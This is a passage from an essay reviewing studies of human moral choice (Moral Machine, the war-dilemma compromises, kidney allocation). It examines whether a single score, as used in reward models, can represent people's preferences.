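which gives an 81% chance that people spare him. In the data, 79% did. Nearly all of the man's advantage comes from the kind of pair he is in, so in form these are pair-dependent weights.

However, a single score could reproduce this particular rule almost exactly by adding one fixed bonus to any side that contains a human. The bonuses would cancel when both sides contain humans and count in full when only one does. The two versions differ only in a few mixed cases, such as a dog against a dog and a man.

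The contrast between more and fewer lives is harder for a single score to reproduce. Averaged over the car's two possible positions, the larger group gets a bonus of about 1.20, regardless of the size difference. Two men therefore lead one man by 0.34 for the extra man plus the 1.20 bonus, or 1.54, which predicts that 82% of people would spare the two. Three men lead two men by the same amount. Under any single score, three men would then have to lead one man by 1.54 + 1.54 = 3.08, and 96% of people would spare the three. The final model gives the three a lead of only 1.88, which predicts that 87% would spare them.

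People may notice that one group is larger and pay less attention to how much larger. But the researchers coded the contrast as a yes-or-no feature, which forces this pattern on the model. A single score in which each additional life adds less than the one before might fit the choices just as well.

Agrawal and colleagues didn't test a neural network that scores each side independently and then compares the two scores, which would have helped to settle the matter. If it had also reached 76.8%, the last 1.2 points would have come from complicated values within a side, not from weights that depend on the pair.

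*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) offers some newer, indirect evidence. It trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on Moral Machine choices from people who had filled in the site's survey. The network takes both sides of a dilemma as input together, so it can compare them freely. It predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, and a slightly larger version predicted 77.5%. The data were selected differently, so these figures can't be compared closely with the 76.8% above, but a model with over 100,000 adjustable numbers evidently captured little that the earlier ones had missed.

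Goel and colleagues also extracted one fixed weight per character from their trained transformer and added up the weights on each side. The transformer chose the side with the higher total in 92.1% of test cases, while always guessing the more common answer would have matched its choice in 77.7%. So although the transformer could use pair-dependent weights, its choices usually matched a simple sum for each side.

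### Three follow-up experiments

Patterns found by searching a dataset may be accidents of that dataset. To test three of the patterns they had found, Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks.

The most interesting of the three experiments involves children crossing illegally. It compares choices between an old woman and a girl with choices where the same adult woman is added to both sides. Any model that sums fixed values predicts no change, because the added woman cancels out. On the website, choices changed little when the girl was crossing legally or there were no signals, but they did change when she was crossing illegally. With the car heading for the old woman, 72% of visitors spared the girl on her own, but only 61% spared the girl's side once an adult was with her. Agrawal and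 colleagues suggest that people excuse children because they don't fully understand that they are breaking a rule, whereas an adult should know better.

In the new experiment, the researchers predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the child was crossing illegally and no difference in the other eight. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the other eight comparisons showed no significant difference. But the percentages in the supplement differ in the wrong direction. In the same dilemma with the girl and the old woman, 81% of participants spared the girl's side when it included the adult and 73% when it did not. The other three comparisons with illegal crossing show the same reversal. Either someone swapped the column headings, or participants were more willing to spare children accompanied by an adult, which would contradict the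 explanation. The main text discusses the result as if it matched the one from the website.

Even if the headings are swapped, the finding is a problem only for models with fixed weights. "Only children, crossing illegally" describes one side of the road, and a single score can give that side any value that fits the choices.

Another experiment compared four kinds of people with a dog. Depending on the car's position and the signals, 63% to 78% of participants spared a criminal, while 79% to 91% spared a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The researchers interpret this as dehumanisation, since people seem not to apply the rule that humans come before animals to criminals. Their final model has a separate "Criminals vs. Animals" feature that cancels most of the bonus for humans. The experiment can't show that this feature is necessary, because it never compared criminals with other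 people, and a low value for criminals in every comparison would produce the same result.

The last experiment tested what people assume when there is no crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman, participants treated her roughly as halfway between legal and illegal, with 55% sparing her over a man, compared with an average of 50% across the legal and illegal versions. When the car was heading for the man, only 14% spared him, compared with an average of 25%. Large people facing athletes fared much like men facing women. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt only to the person they already wanted to save. That would be an odd way to weigh duties, since the preference would decide whether the rule applies. But here too, a single score could fit the results by giving a lower value to sparing a man in the car's path when there is no signal.

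### Objections to the data

The dilemmas are artificial because visitors know for certain who everybody is and who will die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable. This certainty probably also makes the considerations easier to weigh than those in a chatbot answer, where an annotator has to guess whether the person asking about locks is a burglar.

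Some critics object to the Moral Machine itself. The article *Machine Ethics* argues that ethics can't consist in imitating the majority, and it cites the complaint that engineers should ask how a car can avoid killing anyone. These objections are good reasons not to program cars from the results, and Awad and colleagues themselves warn policymakers against treating the data as decisive. But the objections matter much less when the data are used to study how people choose.

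Self-selection is a more serious problem, because visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent any country's population, but argue that the countries fall into groups that match known cultural ones, which random clicking would not produce. The patterns partly held up among the paid participants, but the percentages were quite different. With a criminal in the car's path, a dog in the other lane and no signals, 44% of website visitors spared the criminal, compared with 68% of the paid participants. The paid task also differed in other ways, including checks for inattention, so the sample may not explain the whole gap. Still, the model's exact weights can't be taken as facts about people in general.

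The biggest weakness of this evidence on single scores is that the models pool everyone's choices. The pair-dependent weights in the final model might therefore come from differences between people, as in the earlier example of two groups with different scores. Awad and colleagues found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to the preferences, and none of these split people into groups with opposite preferences. But people of the same age and politics can still disagree.

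Fitting each person separately would avoid the problem if each had made enough choices. In August, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues tried this with 200 of the site's more active users, who had made 69 choices each on average (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). A weighted sum of the characters predicted 60.1% of a person's held-out choices. Accuracy fell to 58.6% after adding squared terms, which let each extra character count for more or less than the last, and to 58.1% after adding combinations of characters.

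We can learn very little from these results about how individuals decide. The models' inputs left out swerving and crossing signals, and 20 or more weights had to be estimated from a few dozen choices. On held-out choices, even the plain weighted sum had an average logarithmic penalty, the measure developers use to train reward models, of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that users often had opposite preferences about the same type of character, but with weights this poorly estimated, some of that disagreement is bound to be chance.

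*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* takes a simpler approach that needs less data. For each of 51,122 people who had answered exactly one full session, it counts how often their 13 choices followed or broke a given principle. These counts give each person a moral profile, but they can't show whether a principle mattered more against some alternatives than against others. Showing that would require the same person to judge one group against several others, which almost never happens when a visitor sees only 13 of 26 million dilemmas.

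## The war dilemma: compromise judgments that fit one ranking

To find out whether a person's moral choices fit a single ranking, researchers need that person's answers to many closely related questions. For *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues collected 42 answers from each of 1,745 American adults. The participants read about a war between two foreign countries, A and B, that A is certain to win. If A fights only on the battlefield, the war will drag on and many soldiers will die, about half from each side. If A also bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and more soldiers will live.

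In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die unless A bombs the cities, and every million civilians killed will save about 2 million soldiers. Participants chose which deaths felt morally right to them: no civilians and 6 million soldiers, 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers, 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, or 3 million civilians and no soldiers. The middle two outcomes are compromises, which the standard dilemmas in moral psychology don't allow.

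The 21 scenarios put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. The total number of deaths was therefore always lowest when A killed the most civilians. Fifteen scenarios offered compromises, and the other six offered only the two extremes. Each participant judged all 21 scenarios under two descriptions of the war. In the baseline description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

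### Two theories of moral conflict

The psychologist Joshua Greene developed his dual-process theory to explain why people judge two runaway-train cases differently. People are often willing to pull a lever that diverts a train from five workers towards one. They are less willing to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the train, even though this would also kill one person and save five. According to Greene, the thought of pushing somebody sets off an emotional alarm against doing harm, while people use a separate process of reasoning to compare the number of lives. In 2012, Cushman and Greene suggested that the alarm is an absolute demand, not a preference that people can weigh against others. They called this idea speculative and said it was important to test.

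If each judgment came from either an alarm that prohibits killing or a count of lives saved, nobody would deliberately choose a compromise in the war dilemma. Killing 1 million civilians violates the prohibition just as killing 3 million does, and it doesn't save the most lives. People might obey the alarm in one scenario and count lives in another, but neither process would lead them to an outcome in between.

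Guzmán and colleagues proposed instead that people have a moral trade-off system that weighs the conflicting values, gives every conceivable outcome a level of rightness, and selects the available outcome with the highest level. They think this happens unconsciously, so people feel the verdict without following the calculation. This resembles Ross's judgment of the whole case, except that the level of rightness is a single score. The weights can change with the situation, for example if the soldiers volunteered, but the theory is testable because they can't change with the available outcomes.

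### Testing for a single ranking

The test comes from economics and uses the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Someone violates the axiom if some of their choices imply that one outcome is at least as good as another, while other choices imply that it is worse. The test assumes that people find the outcome they choose at least as good as everything else on offer. It also assumes that saving more people is better if nobody else dies as a result. Without the second assumption, nobody could fail, because indifference between all outcomes would explain any set of choices.

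Suppose someone makes these two choices:

- They spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, when they could have saved 7 million soldiers and no civilians.
- They save 6 million soldiers and no civilians, when they could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers.

The person chose to spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers rather than save 7 million soldiers, giving up 4 million soldiers to spare the civilians. The person then chose to save 6 million soldiers rather than spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers, refusing to give up 2 million soldiers for the same purpose. No single score can fit both choices. Saving 7 million soldiers is better than saving 6 million, so the first choice implies that sparing the civilians and saving 3 million soldiers scores higher than saving 6 million soldiers. Sparing the civilians and saving 4 million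 soldiers is better than sparing them and saving 3 million, so the second choice implies the reverse.

One careless answer can cause many violations, because contradictions spread through chains of choices. In an example from Guzmán and colleagues, a single cycle of preferences counts as 15 violations. The maximum over the 21 scenarios is 152, and simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61.

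### What people chose

Most participants (71%) chose a compromise under at least one description, and under each description, 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times. They chose a compromise in 58% of the scenarios that offered one, far too often for the choices to be accidental.

Most participants were also consistent. The share who never violated the axiom was 71% under the baseline description and 77% to 78% under the other two. The baseline results were:

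| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Those who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Those who switched between the extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent participants with one answer changed | 39% | 76% | 1 |
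| Simulated: consistent extreme answers plus random compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

The simulation in the last row is the most favorable to Greene's theory, because it assumes that people consistently want extreme outcomes and choose compromises only by mistake. Real and simulated participants differ most among those who compromised six or seven times, the group least likely to be consistent by chance. In this group, 90% of real participants had seven or fewer violations, compared with 27% of simulated ones.

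Pooling different people's answers can distort real choices. Most participants were consistent, but simulated people who took each answer from a random participant had a median of 45 violations.

The test misses some inconsistency. When the researchers changed one answer of a perfectly consistent participant at random, 39% of the altered sets still had no violations. Another 367 participants chose the same extreme in all 42 answers, a pattern that can never violate the axiom. Even a strict rule of sparing as many civilians as possible, and considering soldiers only to break ties, fits a single score here, as does the AI judge's rule of putting harmlessness first.

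At least one inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect the axiom, although Guzmán and colleagues also claim that none can. The rule is to always pick the middle option or, if there are two, the one that saves more soldiers. Someone following it would compromise in all 15 scenarios that allow a compromise and never violate the axiom, because the choices match a ranking based roughly on civilians × soldiers. The rule doesn't require weighing lives. It also doesn't require remembering earlier answers, which weakens the researchers' argument that conscious reasoning couldn't have kept the choices consistent.

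A rule of always picking the middle option can't explain all the results. Someone following it would save about half the soldiers in every scenario with a compromise, but participants on average saved a larger share when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Many people also compromised in only some of the 15 scenarios. Some of the most consistent compromisers may still have followed a rule like this, which makes an option's appeal depend on the other options available. This experiment couldn't distinguish such a rule from a fixed ranking.

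### How much a civilian's life counted

To estimate the weights, Guzmán and colleagues averaged everyone's answers to each scenario and fitted this function:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The elasticity, σ, measures how strongly choices respond when each civilian death saves more soldiers. It was between 1.88 and 1.99 under all three descriptions. The weight on civilians varied much more:

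- 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and the soldiers were conscripts
- 0.61 when neither group was willing
- 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and the civilians had opposed the war

With σ rounded to 2, the function simplifies to v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s). In the scenario with 6 million soldiers at risk and two saved per civilian, the four outcomes get these scores:

| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Score at α = 0.49 | Score at α = 0.61 | Score at α = 0.80 |
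|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The best outcome spares 1 million civilians at the two lower weights and 2 million at the highest. If fractions of a million were possible, s would equal 6 − 2c, and the score would be highest at c = 6α/(4 − 2α). That is about 1.3 million civilians at a weight of 0.61 and exactly 2 million at 0.80.

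The square roots produce compromises because each additional million people adds less to the score than the one before. A fixed weighted sum, αc + (1 − α)s, would almost always favour an extreme. If α is 0.75, one civilian counts as much as three soldiers. Someone with this weight would bomb as much as possible when each civilian death saved more than three soldiers, and not at all when it saved fewer. Their ranking would be the same in both cases, though they might seem to be switching between two moral principles.

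The function accounts for 99.75% of the variation in the averages on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a crowd split between the two extremes would also average out to a compromise. The way each person's choices changed with the description is better evidence that individuals weighed the two groups. In any given scenario, 69% of participants never protected a group more when it was willing than when it was unwilling. Fewer than 1% of simulated people whose answers were each drawn from a random participant were this consistent.

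78% of participants changed at least some of their choices between descriptions, and about half of these had no violations under either description. This half seem to have weighed two values, yet their choices within each description fitted a single ranking, which changed with the description. A single score can represent this if it takes the situation into account, as in the example of the neighbour's flat. A reward model without information on whether the soldiers were volunteers would get many of these choices wrong, but so would a duty-weighing model without that information.

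Participants probably found it easier to be consistent than annotators do, because both values in the dilemma are numbers of lives, while honesty and helpfulness have no obvious common unit. Participants also answered 42 very similar questions in about 15 minutes, which makes it natural to settle on a policy and stick to it.

Another experiment on compromise found that people depart from a simple sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise between groups affected by a health policy. For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of two others, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 versus 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201). When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with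 the larger product, though the product, like the sum, still gives each proposal a single number. In the function for the war dilemma, a product corresponds to an elasticity of 1 and a sum to an infinite elasticity, so the fitted value of about 2 lies between them.

### Greene's reply and other criticism

In a 2023 letter to the same journal, Greene replied that his theory leaves room for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) report in *Reply to Greene* that he also argued the theory can explain why choices respond to the number of lives at stake. He cited his 2014 paper with Amitai Shenhav, in which people integrate emotional aversion with a utilitarian assessment.

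Cosmides and colleagues answered that allowing compromises isn't enough, because the theory also has to explain why the compromises are consistent. Their simulated people responded to the number of lives exactly as participants did on average, but still violated the axiom dozens of times. Cosmides and colleagues also objected that the 2014 paper doesn't specify how many civilians someone should sacrifice.

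The experiment is strong evidence that people can weigh the prohibition on harm against at least some other considerations. It is much weaker evidence against a theory in which emotion and reasoning both contribute to an overall judgment. If people combine the two in the same way each time, they will produce a stable ranking, and choices alone couldn't distinguish this theory from a moral trade-off system.

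Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the dual-process theory is too loosely stated to predict particular choices or response times. They also object to inferring how people reasoned from their choices. If half the participants in a train dilemma pull the lever, the group may be split between two ways of reasoning or may be choosing at random. Similarly, a compromise in the war dilemma could come from weighing lives or from picking the middle option.

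Response times don't fit the original theory well either. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, describe an experiment in which people rated on a seven-point scale whether they would do harm to prevent a greater harm. People were equally quick to give a clear yes and a clear no, and slowest near the middle of the scale. The theory implies instead that accepting the harm should take longer, at least when it involves direct physical force. A single score could explain this pattern of response times if people take longer when two options have similar scores, but so could a conflict between two separate reactions.

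In *Dual process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene accepts that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, and says that his theory "gets much right, but needs revision". He still sees strong evidence for two distinct processes, especially from patients with brain damage. In a 2007 study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, were more willing than other people to do direct harm to save more people. This suggests that the aversion to harm has its own source in the brain, but it doesn't show that healthy people can't weigh that aversion against other considerations.

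### Values people refuse to trade

The war dilemma sets lives against lives, and people may be less willing to trade a life, or a principle, for money. In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people say they wouldn't give up for any amount of something else. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied reactions to such exchanges, which they called taboo trade-offs. Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a large sum on saving a child or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

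The war dilemma involves lives on both sides, like the choice between two children, so its results can't show that people would make taboo trade-offs just as readily. But Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people would often sacrifice a supposedly absolute value if the harm to it was small or unlikely enough. A single score can still represent a protected value that really is absolute, as it can the rule of sparing civilians first, but it is harder to represent someone who refuses to choose at all.

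In *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024), Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues studied conflicts between values that differ in kind. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgments to at least five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In their first study, 75 students in Britain made 160 quick choices between short phrases, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous. Students chose care 70% of the time when it was an option, compared with 57% for fairness, 46% for loyalty, 39% for purity and 37% for authority.

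These choices only partly matched what the students said about their values on a standard questionnaire. The correlations were about 0.5 for care, loyalty and purity, but only 0.30 for authority and 0.20 for fairness, neither statistically significant. In later studies, the relationship with the questionnaire stayed the same when participants had to do a second mental task or had drunk alcohol, which suggests that the choices didn't depend much on careful reasoning. The choices also predicted political attitudes beyond what the questionnaire could.

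The percentages can't show whether each student ranked the five foundations consistently, because they always produce a ranking, even if a student's choices form a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). The wording also matters, since "cruel" may describe a worse fault than "promiscuous". But each student compared every pair of foundations 16 times with varying phrases, so the individual choices could be searched for circles.

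## Kidney allocation: the decision rules of individual people

Participants in the war dilemma weighed only two things, civilians and soldiers. Studies of kidney allocation involve more considerations and ask each person enough questions to fit a separate model to their choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs a day on ten days over two weeks. In Study One, each patient had four features, with three possible values each:

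- decades of life gained from the transplant
- number of child dependents
- alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis
- number of serious crimes committed

Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity. The researchers analysed the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

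Some of these features correspond to Ross's duties. Extra years of life fall under beneficence, and giving criminals lower priority resembles justice, which Ross based on merit.

### How often people change their answers

Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and features reordered so that participants were less likely to recognise them. In one hard pair from Study Two, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20. A also had one more dependent and a healthier weight, but B had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. Participants chose A 63% of the time. On average, each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

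Stability ranged from 86% to 88% for the three hard pairs in Study Two, and from 90% to 95% for the hard pairs in Study One. On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two answered all six pairs the same way every time.

These figures give a rough noise ceiling for models of individuals. A model does best on a repeated pair by predicting the person's usual answer, so its accuracy can't average much more than 86% to 88% on the hard pairs in Study Two. Over all six pairs, the average ceiling was 96% in Study One and 93% in Study Two. As with the Moral Machine ceiling, these figures are a little too high, because the same answers determine what counts as usual. The ceiling may also differ for the other pairs, which were random.

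People seem to change their answers mostly on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices and found that, on the hard pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). The number of features on which the patients differed mattered less. One easy pair also differed on all five features, but four of them favoured the same patient. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will change their answers more often when the scores are close, so such changes aren't in themselves evidence against a single score.

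The researchers also fitted a model to each session separately. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. For simulated participants who applied one strict rule without error, agreement was still only 88% to 89%, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine a model exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed their decision rules. But random errors would also lower agreement, even if someone's rule stayed the same.

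*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, with each patient described by eight features. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A neural network that gives each patient a single score had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The steadiest people also relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they really thought, or getting tired.

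People who can't decide between two patients don't necessarily choose at random when they have to pick one. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes a survey in which 62 people could ask for a coin flip to decide who should get a kidney, while 60 others had to choose a patient. The groups' totals differed significantly even when the researchers counted each coin flip as half a choice for each patient. Forced choices therefore seem to contain some information about people's preferences.

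### What people say they do

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Each participant thought aloud while judging three pairs of patients, two of which Boerstler's participants had found hard. They then rated how well five strategies described their thinking, such as following their gut or choosing the option they would regret least.

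Most people said that giving each feature a weight and comparing the totals best described their thinking. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, people could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Ross, who denied that anyone could calculate the balance of duties, would probably have expected this.

Their explanations of particular choices were often more complicated than a weighted sum. Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Some of their rules fit a single score and others may not:

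- Three people cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. A single score can represent this by giving the same bonus for any number of dependents.
- Two people thought dependents mattered only if the patient or the dependents were young. This also fits a single score, because the bonus depends on facts about one patient.
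- Seven people dismissed small differences. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life instead. This can make a feature's weight depend on the pair.
- Four people gave the patients points. One counted three advantages for A and two for B, then added that dependents and years of life deserved more weight. Pure counting can produce circles, as in the earlier example with help, honesty and harmlessness.

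Another participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only "if the first factor is close". Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 15 and has one, and C would gain 20 and has none. A beats B and B beats C, because in each pair the years are close and the patient with more dependents wins. But C beats A, because a difference of 10 years is not close. Anyone who really followed this rule would have circular preferences, which no single score could fit.

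Other statements seem to support pair-dependent weights but are also consistent with fixed ones. One participant said they gave waiting time more weight in a pair where the patients were more alike in other ways. Someone with fixed weights could say the same thing, because waiting time is more likely to decide the choice when the other differences are small.

The interviews can't show how closely people follow the rules they describe. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and some confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. *Moral Change or Noise?* also compared people's own ratings of the features with models of their choices. The steadiest participants had some of the largest mismatches between the two, probably because they rated more features as important than the few they used.

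### The two-stage model

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn rules like these from someone's choices. In the first stage, an editing rule turns each feature of a patient into a number. For example, it might turn zero dependents into 0 and any other number into 1. In the second stage, the model adds up the edited numbers for each patient and compares the totals:

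P(A over B) = σ(Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ))

Here Aᵢ is A's value on feature i, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature. The model learns separate rules for each person. In the kidney studies, each rule must be monotonic, meaning that increasing a feature either never helps a patient or never hurts them. Each rule can also depend on one other feature of the same patient. For example, years of life might matter only for patients without dependents.

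Cousins and colleagues derive the model from axioms about how a person chooses:

1. It makes no difference which patient comes first, so the chances of choosing A and of choosing B add up to 1.
2. The chance of choosing A over C can be worked out from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient who would lose to the first with exactly that probability.
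4. If two features of a patient change, the effect of both changes can be worked out from the effect of each one alone.

A weaker version of the fourth axiom exempts certain features, which allows the other editing rules to depend on them.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score. The fourth divides that score into a separate part for each feature. To get from there to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options, the model needs two more assumptions. One is that odds multiply, as in the Bradley-Terry model, which makes σ the logistic function. The other is that each editing rule just multiplies the feature by a fixed weight, so hᵢ(x) = wᵢx. The formula then becomes

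P(A over B) = σ(Σ wᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ))

which is the fixed weighted sum of duties from earlier. The two-stage model keeps the addition but allows thresholds and diminishing returns.

Cousins and colleagues say their second axiom, "weak transitivity", doesn't assume a single underlying score. That may be true of the axiom alone, but their theorem shows that the first three axioms together imply one. The second axiom is also much stronger than the weak stochastic transitivity described earlier, despite the similar name.

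Without the second axiom, giving each patient a number would rule out almost nothing. Suppose A, B and C get the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The differences are −1 for A minus B, −2 for B minus C and 3 for C minus A. Each pair has a different value, so the second stage could choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The numbers restrict the possible choices only if the patient with the higher number must be chosen.

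### A simulated decision-maker

Nobody knows exactly which rules real people use, so Cousins and colleagues also tested the model on five simulated decision-makers with known rules, which they based on the interviews. The first, DM1, gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. It then subtracts patient B's points from patient A's, adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses A if the result is positive.

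Suppose patient A would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years, while patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited eight years. A gets one point and B gets two, so DM1 chooses B 84% of the time. If B had only one dependent, nothing would change. If B had waited five years, they would tie and DM1 would choose at random.

The two-stage model learned both thresholds from DM1's choices: the jump from zero dependents to one, and the jump at six years of waiting. Logistic regression can't represent either jump, because it gives a second dependent as much weight as the first. But the two-stage model was only slightly more accurate, predicting 76% of held-out choices compared with 74% for logistic regression. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, predicted 68%. No model could get close to 100%, because DM1 often chooses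 at random.

DM1 doesn't satisfy the model's axioms. Take three patients who differ only in gaining 10, 15 and 20 years of life. DM1 prefers 15 to 10, 20 to 15 and 20 to 10 with a probability of 84% each, because the higher number always earns exactly one point. If the first two one-point leads had come from dependents and waiting time instead, they would have added up to two points, and the third probability would have been 98%. This violates the second axiom, which requires the first two probabilities to determine the third. The two-stage model can only approximate this part of the rule, because it scores each patient without using the number of years the other would gain.

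### Prediction or fidelity

For the real participants, Cousins and colleagues used Boerstler's data without the repeated pairs. This left 15 people in Study One and 40 in Study Two, with an average of 383 and 330 choices each. They trained each person's model on 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The average held-out accuracies were:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
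| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry model with a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no better than logistic regression in Study One and only one point better in Study Two. The two models also had comparable accuracy for every individual participant. There may have been little room for improvement, especially in Study Two, where people gave their usual answer to the repeated pairs only 93% of the time.

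The logistic regression here is a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum, so the last row is not evidence against single scores. The neural network version probably did badly in Study Two because it was hard to train on a few hundred choices. In tests with 10 to 100 training choices, the two-stage model needed fewer choices than the others to reach high accuracy, though its advantage was clearest with the simulated decision-makers.

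Any important gain is therefore in how closely the model follows a person's reasoning. One participant in Study One seemed to consider years of life only for patients without dependents, and to care much more about the first dependent than the second. The two-stage model captured both patterns and predicted 78% of this person's choices. Logistic regression captured neither pattern but still predicted 76%. The difference is well within the variation between test runs.

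But the only good evidence that the models capture the rules people actually use comes from simulated decision-makers, whose rules the researchers already knew. Nobody asked this participant whether the rules were right. The studies also make rules hard to tell apart. In Study One, patients could have only 0, 1 or 2 dependents, so a threshold and a straight line that agree on 0 and 2 differ only for patients with one dependent. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test how well people understand and trust the models.

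Matching people's decision rules could matter even if it doesn't improve predictions. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI systems should reason like their users, reports a survey in which many users called this "essential" when an AI's reasons were important to them. That is a good reason to find out which rules people follow, but users could also place too much trust in a model that only appears to reason as they do.

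### Whether anyone's choices fall outside a single score

Every two-stage model fitted to real people gives each patient a single score. It adds up that patient's edited features without using the other patient's, even when the rule for editing one feature depends on another of that patient's features. The decision trees, random forests and ordinary neural networks could compare the two patients freely, but they predicted choices less accurately than the two-stage models. If weights that vary with the pair of patients had a large effect on people's choices, these more flexible models should have had an advantage, although a few hundred choices may have been too few for them to learn the effect.

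A counting rule is the most plausible exception. The simulated decision-maker DM5 chooses the patient favoured by more features, and it was the only one for which the two-stage model didn't beat both logistic regression and the neural network. Cousins and colleagues describe their second stage as a form of counting, but it averages the edited values. It can't count the features on which each patient is ahead, because the editing rules never compare the two patients.

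Even so, on random pairs a weighted sum can closely match the results of counting the features on which each patient is ahead. In Study One, if every value is equally likely, one patient is ahead on more features in about 77% of pairs. An equally weighted sum favors the same patient in 97% of those pairs, with ties broken at random. Logistic regression's 90% accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that some participants were counting.

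To find out, researchers would need to choose the pairs deliberately. They could show people three patients whose features follow the same pattern as the earlier ratings for help, honesty and harmlessness, where counting produces a circle and a weighted sum doesn't. They would have to ask about the same three patients many times, because people often change their answers to hard pairs.

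## Everyday dilemmas: ten named dimensions fitted to each person

In the kidney studies, researchers described each patient with a few numbers and collected hundreds of choices from each participant. Chatbot answers are texts with no such numbers attached, and few people would judge 300 pairs of them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried to fit a duty-weighing model to texts using only 20 choices per person.

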